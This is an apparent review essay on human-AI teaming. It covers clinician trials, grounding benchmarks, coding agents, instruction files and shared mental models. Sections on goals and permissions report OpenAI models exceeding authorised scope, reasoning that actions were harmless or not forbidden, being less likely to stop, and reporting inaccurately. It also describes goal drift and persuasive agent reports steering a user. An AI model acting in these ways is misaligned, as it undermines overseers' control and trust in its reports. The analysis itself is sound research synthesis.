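Another option is to give the doctor a warning about each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial with 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. They judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating shown with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher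 than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result supports the one-sided view, because the doctors improved after receiving better information about the AI. The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark figure, which didn't show them which recommendations to doubt, but the trial tested only the two together. It is also unclear how well the method works on ChatGPT's own errors, because other language models may catch a mistake that a researcher planted but make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

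People may work with an AI to save time as well as to improve accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as people who reviewed the records by hand, and much faster. A hospital could reasonably want such a team even if it never achieved complementarity.

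### Why teams fall short

People may do badly with an AI because they have a poor model of it. Nurses in the nurse study could not tell when predictions were wrong, and doctors in the traffic-light trial did better with a warning. Both findings support this idea. It also explains why the pathologists in the Google interviews first asked about an assistant's strengths and limitations.

Participants may form poor mental models of the AI because they get too little practice with it. Most experiments end before anyone could learn a complicated error boundary, and the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that feedback helps. The evidence is still correlational, and more practice cannot help where errors follow no pattern or where the person knows too little to improve on the AI's answer.

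How the work is organised probably matters too. Pooling the person's and the AI's judgments can produce better results than either partner alone, even when leaving the person to weigh the AI's advice does not. Useful knowledge must therefore sometimes be lost when the person weighs the advice. A better mental model is not the only remedy, because a better procedure can also recover some of that knowledge.

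There is less evidence that teams fall short because the AI has no model of the person. None of these clinical trials compared an AI that had a record of the individual clinician's habits with the same AI without one. The bird-identification result shows that a person and an AI can achieve complementarity without such a model, so a two-way model is not necessary for single judgements, though it might still help. Trials that score one diagnosis at a time cannot show whether a team needs one for longer work, in which each member has to anticipate what the other will do.

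Different comparisons could separate these explanations.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor model of the AI | Tell one group where the AI fails, and ask everyone to predict its errors | Informed doctors predict better, and reject more wrong advice but no more right advice |
| Too little practice | Show one group the correct answer after each case | The groups start level, and the one with feedback pulls ahead |
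| Poor workflow | Collect both opinions separately, then let either the doctor or a formula combine them | The formula does better with the same opinions |
| AI has no model of the doctor | Give the AI either this doctor's past record or another doctor's | The doctor's own record helps more |

The last comparison needs another doctor's record because an AI with any record might behave differently from one with none. It might, for example, give longer explanations or raise more doubts, and so help everyone a little. If the AI has a record in both groups, the groups differ only in whether that record is the doctor's own. If a pathologist grades high when unsure, an AI with her record could question her 3+4, while an AI with a colleague's record might question the wrong grade.

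Researchers could vary feedback, workflow and the AI's records in one trial, which would also show whether their effects depend on each other. Feedback might matter less, for example, if a formula makes the final decision. Each doctor would need far more than six cases, and the mistakes should be ones the AI actually made, so that doctors have a real error boundary to learn. Adding a group that gets the same wrong advice from a human colleague would test the objection that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised.

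## Can today's AI systems hold a team's goals and accepted methods?

A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion has already decided the goal of the work, but an AI agent that spends days building software has to find out what its client wants, keep working towards it over hundreds of steps, and use only methods the client accepts. In Orasanu's terms, an agent could know its teammates' goals without knowing their likely methods.

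An agent passes Jonker's test for sharing its team's goal if its answers to questions about that goal are equivalent to its teammates' answers. But it could answer correctly and then do something else, so researchers also have to look at what it does.

### Do language models check what people mean?

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and a model that always acts at once has little opportunity to ask what the user meant. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) describes an early test in which language models wrote turns for conversations between people, given the same context as the human speakers. The models' turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human turns to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question or a sign of having understood. Lindley and colleagues cite this as evidence that models assume common ground when they should be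 building it.

The figure describes models that developers have long since replaced. It also measures models against human habits, although someone typing a command to a chatbot may not want it to say "uh huh". A better test would show whether missing grounding acts lead to mistakes.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle from research on human pairs. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must recreate the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. After a practice round, each pair solves four puzzles that use the same pieces in different arrangements. A pair that has agreed on names for the pieces, such as "the spiral", should need fewer words and make fewer mistakes in later puzzles.

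Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's progress. The researchers counted correct solutions, words and turns, and recorded what each partner called the pieces. Another language model labeled each message as a presentation, clarification, repair or acceptance.

Pairs with GPT-4.1 solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the work, as human pairs had in earlier studies, but their accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles. Human pairs had talked more when the Helper could not see the work, to make up for the missing view. Pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words either way, and they asked for and offered fewer corrections when the view was hidden, when they needed them most.

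A possible explanation, based on the message logs, is that people who get no useful answer to a question have little reason to ask another. When one Worker asked whether a piece was right, GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next instruction. Another participant told it to rotate a piece, then had to give the same correction for the same piece in the next puzzle.

The participants did adapt to the model. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers from its software, and some people began using these numbers in their own instructions, such as "put ID0 on 0,0". But the model kept repeating long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" after its partner had shortened them.

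Only ten people played in each combination of role and view. The study also had no all-human pairs, so the comparison with people depends on older experiments, many of which used speech. Poelitz and colleagues warn that another model, or the same one with different instructions, might behave differently. They mention two 2026 studies in which people and AI did settle on shared names for things. But a model can repeat its partner's words without keeping track of the task, so shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of common ground than a correctly placed piece.

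### Asking the client before starting work

Newer models can do much better when instructed to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client for as many rounds as it likes, then has to build the software without further help.

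When the questions end, the test splits into two runs that start from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. The two runs never exchange information, so the questions in the second cannot give the builder hints. Researchers who study people cannot isolate their questions this way, so asking someone about a mental model may change it.

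For two of the nine models, Li and colleagues varied how much the agent could find out. The table gives the share of tasks in which the software passed every test.

| What the agent could find out | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request and project files only | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The same files, plus the complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

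Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between the incomplete and complete requirements for one model and 52% for the other. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed 67% of tasks after questioning the client. It also helped write the tasks, questions and reference solutions, which may have favoured it, although two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency.

In the two runs, an agent that explained a requirement correctly usually also wrote code that met it. The code passed the corresponding tests in 86% to 91% of such cases, depending on the model, compared with only 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong. Still, for each model, 6% to 8% of all requirements had a correct explanation but faulty code.

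Even when the client fully disclosed an initially hidden requirement, agents still got it wrong 3% to 6% of the time. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the client had presented the requirement, but no one had established that the agent understood it.

Real clients are harder to question than the simulated one, which had the complete requirements from the start, never changed them, and had a second AI system checking its replies. Li and colleagues also told the agents to clarify important details, so the results do not show how often an agent would ask without being told.

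*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines what agents do with incomplete instructions in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. The researchers used 69 families of tasks based on real incidents and varied how clear the intention was, how precisely the instruction identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five configurations of widely used coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous. Signs that an action could do widespread damage only weakly affected their behaviour, whereas a careful colleague would ask more often as the possible damage grew.

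Training can make agents ask more questions. *CLEAT* (2026) reports on agents trained to judge when a question is worthwhile. They asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so the paper also reports how accurately agents told vague instructions from complete ones. The trained agents were right 83.95% of the time. Some other methods produced similar rates of asking but much worse judgement about when to ask.

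### What instruction files change

By default, a language model keeps nothing from earlier conversations. It works from its context, the text it receives for the current step, so a goal established in one session has to be supplied again in the next. Teams therefore write instruction files, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software adds to the context at the start of a session. Some agents also save notes that they can search later, and some teams keep a shared repository for people and agents.

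Developers of coding agents recommend instruction files, and more than 60,000 public software projects have one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects with developer-written files and 300 tasks from better-known projects without them. The agents worked with no file, an AI-written file or, where one existed, the developers' file.

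On the 138 tasks, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4% and the AI-written ones lowered it by 2%. Either difference could be due to chance. AI-written files also raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Costs rose because agents searched more files and ran more tests.

The agents followed the files, but this had little effect on whether they succeeded. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it.

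This is weak evidence against sharing goals with agents, because the goals were already clear. An AI had rewritten each of the 138 tasks as a detailed description with precise specifications. The tests also checked only whether the software worked. If a team uses uv and an agent uses something else, the tests may pass even though the team would send the work back. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for unusual practices.

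Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code and Codex passed between 53% and 59% of runs whether they had no context file, the whole file in context, or a set of project notes to consult. Khatri inspected the near misses and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not information. In one, the software had to renew a login before it expired, but the agent made it retry after the login had failed. However, with at most 17 tasks per agent, the study had about a 40% chance of missing even a 30-percentage-point difference.

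In contrast, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with a file finished in 130 seconds on average, compared with 163 without one, and wrote about 20% less text. One of Khatri's projects suggests how both findings could be true. Its file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in context, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, in five tasks, so it needs a proper test. But a file plausibly saves time when it contains something the agent could not easily discover, and wastes time when it describes folders the agent would have found anyway.

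### How agents lose a goal, or keep the wrong one

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent's software compresses the earlier part into a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, describes how this can silently remove safety constraints. The summary keeps whatever seems relevant to the task, and a constraint seems irrelevant until the agent is about to break it. For example, a user may say at the start that nobody should touch the customer database. If the database doesn't come up again until 300 steps later, the summary may no longer include that instruction.

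An agent can lose track of a goal even when the goal is still in its context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which the goal is missing from later contexts, from "binding drift", in which the goal and the thing it concerns are both present but the agent fails to connect them. Suppose the instructions protect the customer database, and a technical note says that customer records are stored on a server called "crm-2". An agent may have both pieces of information and still clear space on crm-2. Repeating the instruction would help with commitment drift, but in this example the team would need to record which servers the instruction covers.

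A larger memory would not solve everything either. *The Horizon Gap* discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly connected to how full the model's context was.

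Agents can also pick up a wrong goal from one another. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded shares for a fictional hedge fund and were told to maximise its profits. Recent models kept to this goal well under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. A human colleague who inherits half-finished work may do the same. The danger is greater in a shared repository, where many agents can start from one agent's mistaken notes.

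An agent has to resist accidental changes to its team's goals and accept deliberate ones. Lindley and colleagues' agents kept a goal for too long because they consulted goal files that no longer reflected the team's thinking. The text in an agent's context may not show whether a change is accidental or deliberate.

### Knowing the goal and knowing what is allowed

An agent can pursue the right goal using methods its team would never accept. For example, someone who asks an agent to free up disk space probably doesn't want it to delete last year's accounting records.

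Two cases at OpenAI in 2026 involve this kind of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised during internal tests.

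An agent might behave this way because it lacks a model of the rules or because it has one but fails to act on it. Suppose a team tells an agent to share results only with the team, and the agent posts them on a public forum. The instruction may have dropped out of its context. The agent may have had the instruction but mistaken the forum for a private one. Or it may have identified the forum as public and posted anyway, because someone there could help it finish the job.

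To investigate, developers could borrow the method of *SWE-Clar*. They would copy the agent as it was just before it posted, then ask the copy what the rules were and whether they allowed the post.

| What the copy answers | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It knows of no rule | Nobody stated the rule, or a summary dropped it | State the rule, and store it where compression cannot remove it |
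| It states the rule but thinks the post is allowed | The agent does not connect the rule with this case | Define the terms, give examples, and have the agent ask when unsure |
| It states the rule and says the post is forbidden | The agent did not act on what it had | Change the training, block the action, or require a person's approval |

Asking the question may prompt the copy to consider a rule that the original was ignoring. A correct answer therefore shows that the information was available to the agent, but not that the agent used it when it acted.

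Tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, provide some evidence of the last kind of fault. The UK's AI Security Institute ran it through simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

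A longer list of rules would not have stopped a model that had already concluded it was breaking one. The excuse that nobody had forbidden the action is harder to classify. It could reflect a poor understanding of how permission works, but in some tests the model went ahead even though the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute notes that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have affected its behaviour.

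OpenAI has not yet established why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying in scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before completing a task, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. If an agent has no password for a server, the team may have forgotten to provide one or withheld it on purpose. An agent trained to overcome obstacles will look for a way in, while one trained to be cautious will stop and ask. To choose well, an agent needs to know why it has no password and be willing to stop.

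OpenAI built new tests for the earlier long-horizon model, worked on its alignment, monitored whole runs, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. Monitoring can catch a forbidden act whether the agent missed the rule or ignored it. But if nobody has written a rule down, monitoring can't supply it to the agent or check for violations of it.

### What people leave unsaid

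Some of these failures begin with people. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that aligning agents with human goals is difficult partly because people often struggle to say what their goals are. In the conversations that Li and colleagues used for *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. An agent that asks all its questions at the start may therefore ask some before the client can answer them.

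Teams are also poor at recording the reasons for their decisions. In the machine-learning team that Lindley and colleagues studied, members rarely wrote down the trade-offs or the alternatives they had rejected. People who had attended the meeting remembered some of these, but others were forgotten. An agent that reads only the final decision may suggest an alternative that the team ruled out a month earlier. It also cannot judge whether the decision still holds after circumstances change.

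People may correct an AI agent less than they would a new employee, even though it probably needs more correction and they need not worry about its feelings. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. This may help explain why AI systems get so little feedback.

Writing everything down would not solve this. The scientific team in Lindley and colleagues' study kept a large shared store of information, but people did not always check it for updates, and agents did not reliably bring up relevant earlier work. A short note on what the team forbids and why would probably be more useful than another description of the project.

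### Agents that change their own plans

Even a well-informed team may find an agent hard to follow. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that agents that can change their own plans strain theories of teamwork developed for more predictable partners. In those theories, teammates compare their predictions with what happened, correct their models, and gradually come to agree. This works if what they are predicting stays reasonably stable.

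Lou and colleagues see three sources of instability in an agent. It forms its plan as it works, so nobody can check the whole plan beforehand. Its explanations and reports can be fluent without being well founded. And its objectives, limits and abilities can change between sessions because of a new model version, new tools or stored memories. The third source is broader than the update problem Bansal and colleagues studied, since a doctor's diagnostic program kept the same job after an update.

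Under these conditions, communication may make matters worse. Suppose an agent has drifted from its user's goal and sends her a persuasive progress report. She revises her idea of the project to match and approves the next step. The agent treats her approval as confirmation and goes further in the same direction. After several rounds, they agree about what is happening and what comes next, but she no longer controls where the project is going. Inaccurate reporting by the agent, another of OpenAI's concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, would make this more likely.

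Human colleagues also change their plans and write persuasive reports, but Lou and colleagues argue that shared norms and personal accountability limit how far a person will go, and that agents lack the same constraints. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how often such spirals occur. The trading experiments suggest that recent agents can be quite steady when nobody gives them a bad example, and in the tests of instruction files they followed specific directions closely.

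A team can also reduce the instability by keeping the same version of a model until a project ends, limiting the agent's tools, and requiring approval before the agent changes its objective. These measures do not make each step predictable, but people can still plan around an agent if they know it will stop before it spends money or contacts anyone outside the team. This works only if the agent stops reliably, and GPT-6.1 Astra was not dependable enough in this respect for OpenAI to release it.

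## Should the human and the AI know the same things or different things?

An AI agent that stops before spending money has to agree with its team about what needs approval, but that doesn't mean they should agree about everything. An AI that knew exactly what its human partner knows and made the same mistakes might save her time, but it could never correct her.

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the AI is right about 90 and the doctor about 80. If she is right only about patients the AI also gets right, the team cannot do better than 90, however well she chooses between their answers. With the same individual accuracy, the team could reach 100 if she is right about all ten patients the AI gets wrong, because the two would then make their mistakes on different patients.

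### The case for difference

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework on such differences. It divides a team's thinking into attention, memory and reasoning, and asks what people and AI systems each do well and badly. An AI can watch many streams of data without tiring, but it often fails on unforeseen problems. People miss routine signals when tired, but they can notice an odd case whose meaning depends on context. An AI can store and retrieve far more than people can, but it may present outdated or invented information with confidence, so people have to check its sources. In reasoning, an AI can keep track of stated goals and point out inconsistencies, while people weigh values and take responsibility.

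Gonzalez and colleagues expect the largest gains in complex, uncertain tasks where human and AI errors differ enough to offset each other. In a loan office, for example, the AI would score applications and officers would judge the borderline cases. Their framework contains no new data, and much of the evidence behind it comes from laboratory studies and early prototypes.

Differences in knowledge are useful only if people know whom to ask. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extends transactive memory, a group's shared understanding of who knows what, to groups that include AI. A search engine adds a great deal to a team's knowledge, but someone still has to think of searching. Shaikh and Eppich report that people in human-AI teams tend to fall back on brief exchanges about the task, so the AI's information may never come up.

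Human groups have a similar problem, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. In *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) thought an AI might help, since it probably holds information that nobody else has. They also thought a nurse might find it easier to contradict a senior doctor if she could point to the AI's data.

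Researchers randomly assigned 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses to 45 teams of four. Each team treated a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that adapts its settings to the patient, and everyone had worked with it for at least six months. Observers coded 9,850 events from recordings of the simulations, such as a question to a colleague, a search through the ventilator's data or a new idea about the diagnosis.

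The better-performing half of the teams did not consult the ventilator more often than the other half. But immediately after consulting it, their members proposed a new diagnosis or voiced a doubt more often than chance would predict. In the other half, neither pattern was strong enough to rule out chance. In both halves, people offered new ideas about the diagnosis less often than chance would predict after asking a human colleague a question.

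These results fit the case for the human and the AI knowing different things, but they don't show that the ventilator's information made the teams better. Skilled clinicians may be better both at interpreting a ventilator's data and at treating patients. The analysis also counted only the next coded event, so it would not link a question to a colleague with a diagnosis suggested after a second question. Bienefeld and colleagues recorded what people did, not their beliefs about who knew what. The ventilator monitored the patient and had no model of the staff.

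### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who treats an AI as an independent source of evidence can go wrong if the AI's evidence is not independent of their own. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's announcement of research on this problem, gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose the radiologist and the AI are deciding whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and the odds are even before either considers the evidence. Each has three clues, and every clue doubles the odds of a tumour. They share two of the clues, so together they have only four different ones.

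| Whose evidence | Clues counted | Odds of a tumour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| AI alone | 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Both, counting shared clues once | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Both, counting shared clues twice | 6 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

To get the right answer, the radiologist has to multiply her odds by the AI's and divide by the odds from the shared clues alone, which gives 8 × 8 / 4 = 16, or 16 to 1. If she treats the AI's opinion as independent, she leaves out the division and gets 64 to 1. She would get 64 to 1 even if she and the AI had seen the same three clues and the AI had told her nothing new.

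In this example every clue points the same way, so counting the shared clues twice makes the radiologist overconfident but doesn't change which answer she favours. Suppose instead that each of the two shared clues doubles the odds of a tumour, but each partner's remaining clue cuts them to a third. Each partner alone arrives at odds of 4 to 3 in favour of a tumour. The radiologist sees that they agree, multiplies the two sets of odds, and gets 16 to 9, or 64%. Counting every clue once gives 4 to 9, or 31%. Both partners reasoned correctly from their own evidence, but together they favour the less likely answer. To find the mistake, she would need to know which clues the AI had used, not just that some of them were the same as hers.

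Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the paper behind the announcement, model this problem. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, which is two-thirds in the example. The model describes the person by two possible biases:

- Correlation awareness is how far she allows for the overlap. It runs from 0, if she treats the AI's evidence as independent, to 1, if she allows for the overlap fully.
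- Trust is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, as a multiple of the weight it should have given the overlap she believes in. A trust of 1 is correct by that standard, and anything lower is undertrust.

The two biases can partly cancel out. In the example, the radiologist and the AI each have enough evidence for three doublings of the odds, and the correct combined total is four. If she ignores the overlap but trusts the AI fully, she counts 3 + 3 = 6 doublings. If she ignores the overlap but gives the AI's evidence only a third of its weight, she happens to get the correct total, 3 + 1 = 4.

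A perfectly rational person would never do worse, on average, with the AI's evidence than without it, but someone who ignores its overlap with what they already know can. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of a tumour. She has one clue that doubles the odds and two that each halve them, so her odds are 1 to 2. The AI's only clue is the one that doubles the odds. If she counts it again, she wrongly raises the odds to even.

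According to the model, a person who ignores the overlap risks this harm when the overlap is greater than 1 minus half her trust. More than half of the AI's clues would have to duplicate hers if she trusted it fully, and more than three-quarters if her trust were one-half. The AI also has to be weak, because a stronger one brings enough new evidence to outweigh the double counting. An even stronger AI does better alone than with her. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise finds that it can be best to withhold a weak AI's advice.

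Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. In the 2,199 cases analysed, people's accuracy rose from 61% to 82% after they saw the AI's response. People working with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. People working with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

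The main problem in these data was that people trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data did not fit a model in which people ignored the overlap completely. With so little trust, even someone who did ignore it would risk harm from double counting only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. The experiment therefore did not show the harm that the model predicts. Some evidence of the bias itself comes from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), in which Alex Moehring, who has studied fact-checkers and radiologists working with AI, says that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's.

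Kong and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much accuracy would improve if people judged better when to trust the AI. Whenever a person and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question over repeated attempts. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, whereas people had chosen it in 70%. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points to 87.7%, still slightly below that of GPT-4o alone.

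With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the people. Kong and colleagues explain this by noting that people could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule had only two numbers. The rule also used information that users don't have about how often an AI gets a particular question right. The 2.6 points are therefore a rough guide to what calibration might achieve with a strong AI, not the result of training anyone.

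A more capable AI does not necessarily have a smaller share of its knowledge in common with its user. If a user knows 30 of the 100 clues in a field, and an AI draws its clues at random from the same 100, she will already know about 30% of the AI's clues whether it has 10 or 60. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to supply what people miss, which requires developers to find out what that is, as Google's developers did for the prostate assistant.

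### Experiments on shared models

Other experiments have tested whether human-AI teams benefit from having more in common. In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble and colleagues compared all-human teams of three with teams that had one or two AI teammates. The teams had to allocate scarce resources within a time limit in NeoCITIES, an emergency-response simulation.

Understanding developed step by step in both kinds of team, and communication sped it up. Explicitly sharing goals and communicating about actions especially helped the human-AI teams. But people trusted their AI teammates less and felt that their team shared less understanding. The similarity of mental models was also inconsistent in these teams.

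Whether team members feel they have a common understanding is measured only by self-report. The similarity of their mental models is a better measure, but researchers who compare people's models with each other cannot score a team of one human and two AI teammates, because it has no second person to compare.

*Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (Walsh, 2023), a Georgia Tech dissertation, tests more directly whether the person and the AI each need to understand the other. It studied pairs of one person and one AI, varying how correct their task models were and how complete their team models were. Performance improved when both partners had a model of each other, but when only one did, some aspects of performance improved and others got worse.

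*Influence of Human-AI Team Structuring on Shared Mental Models*, a poster by Narayanan and Feigh, reports that performance and workload improved most when the partners had both similar models of the task and models of each other. These results count against the view that people need only an accurate model of the AI. They also come closest so far to testing whether the AI needs a model of the person.

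But this earlier work offers little evidence on whether partners should know different things. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, point out that the partners had the same role and much the same information. In addition, mutual understanding helped when people had imperfect models of the task, so someone who already understands the task well might gain less.

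In their own experiment, Narayanan and Feigh gave team members different jobs. A human manager had to place food and a generator on a map of a storm-struck city. One AI agent suggested where to put the food and another where to put the generator. Each agent also supplied a map that combined information about flooding and no-go areas. Eighty people, recruited online and split into four groups of 20, each completed 12 tasks.

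For half of the participants, the agents combined the information in the same way, so their maps were identical, and both were wrong in six of the 12 tasks. For the other half, the agents combined it differently, so the maps could conflict, but the manager always had access to a correct one. Within each half, the researchers told one group about the agents' errors and how those errors affected the maps. This explanation served as the participants' team model.

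When the maps were identical, the explanation had no detectable effect on decision quality. When the maps conflicted, people without the explanation made better decisions on average. People who had the explanation were faster, opened fewer maps, and reported less mental demand and effort. They also accepted the agents' suggestions more often, but were no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

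Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflict made participants without the explanation more vigilant, while the explanation at first gave the others an "illusion of understanding". Scores rose by about 1.0 percentage point per task with the explanation and 0.6 without it, but each estimate has a margin of 0.4 either way, so the experiment doesn't establish that participants with the explanation learned faster. A longer trial could show whether they would eventually have overtaken those without it.

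The experiment therefore gives mixed support for sharing. An accurate team model saved people effort but did not improve their average decisions. The agents with matching models also made the same mistakes, so the manager had no correct map in half of the tasks. When the agents disagreed, the manager could at least see that something was wrong.

### Measuring the AI's side

Researchers can know what an AI's model contains if they wrote it themselves. Narayanan and Feigh decided how their agents would combine information, so they did not have to elicit the agents' models. This approach doesn't work for a language model. Their poster describes measuring both human and AI mental models as a continuing challenge, because the right technique depends on the task and its goals.

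Researchers could apply Jonker's definition by questioning a separate copy of a language model, as in *SWE-Clar*. Similarity scores would need a different baseline, though, because language models have learned a lot about people in general. Suppose a model and the nurse it works with give equivalent answers to eight out of ten questions about how she works, but the model's answers also match those of nurses on other wards on seven out of ten. Despite the high score, the model has learned very little about this particular nurse.

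A language model's answers can change with the wording of a question and may not match its behaviour, so researchers should ask each question in several ways and report answers and behaviour separately. Neither measure can show that a person and an AI represent the task in the same way.

### What to share and what to keep apart

The arguments for knowing different things and for knowing the same things are mostly about different kinds of knowledge. Partners can correct each other if they have different evidence and skills and make different mistakes, and they can coordinate if they agree about goals, roles and permitted methods. The table applies this division to the pathologist and the prostate assistant.

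| Kind of knowledge | Should it be the same? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and priorities | Yes | Whether the evidence would justify treating this patient |
| Roles and permitted methods | Yes | The final grade is hers, and no slide leaves the hospital without permission |
| Standards | Yes | What counts as pattern 4 |
| Evidence and skills | Not necessarily | She knows the patient's history, and the assistant is good at telling group 1 from group 2 |
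| Sources of each opinion | Yes | Both grades come from the same slide |

The human and the AI should both know what evidence the other has used, because differences in their evidence are hard to use otherwise. The radiologist could not correctly combine her odds with the AI's until she knew which clues they had in common. For the same reason, the pathologist should be less reassured by the assistant's agreement if it has seen only the slide that misled her.

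Some research supports having the human and the AI share goals and expectations while holding different information. Gonzalez and colleagues want people and AI to contribute different strengths, but they also tell designers to define goals, constraints, roles and decision rights. They warn that incomplete or divergent mental models lead to mistakes in delegation. Schelble and colleagues found that explicit goals helped human-AI teams. Narayanan and Feigh write that when mental models converge, members share expectations but do not have to hold the same information. Stout and colleagues' fighter crew is an example of such a team.

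Methods and errors are harder to separate than the table suggests. If the assistant learned from slides graded by the pathologist's own teachers, it would share her standards but probably also her blind spots. A hospital wants both partners to use "pattern 4" the same way without overlooking the same glands. Developers might achieve this by having a wider group of specialists label the slides using one written standard.

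Partners can also know different things when they have the same evidence. In Kong and colleagues' model, both partners read a shared clue the same way, so the second reading adds nothing. But real readers make mistakes, and two pathologists who study the same slide may notice different things. A second nurse who checks a drug dose may catch an error even though she has the same chart. These checks are useful because the two people are unlikely to make the same mistake.

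Agreement about goals can also be harmful if the goal is bad. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that an AI could act as a devil's advocate and expose hidden assumptions. It could do this while sharing the team's goal, but the team would have to agree that questioning the goal was part of its role. Otherwise people might mistake its objections for a malfunction and ignore them.

None of these experiments varied goals and evidence separately, so they only indirectly support the idea that partners should share goals but have different evidence. A better test would give each person and AI either the same priorities or slightly different ones, and give each partner three clues, either the same as the other's or different. Some teams would learn which clues both partners had. If the idea is right, teams should do best with the same priorities and different clues, and knowing which clues they share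 should make them less likely to be overconfident.

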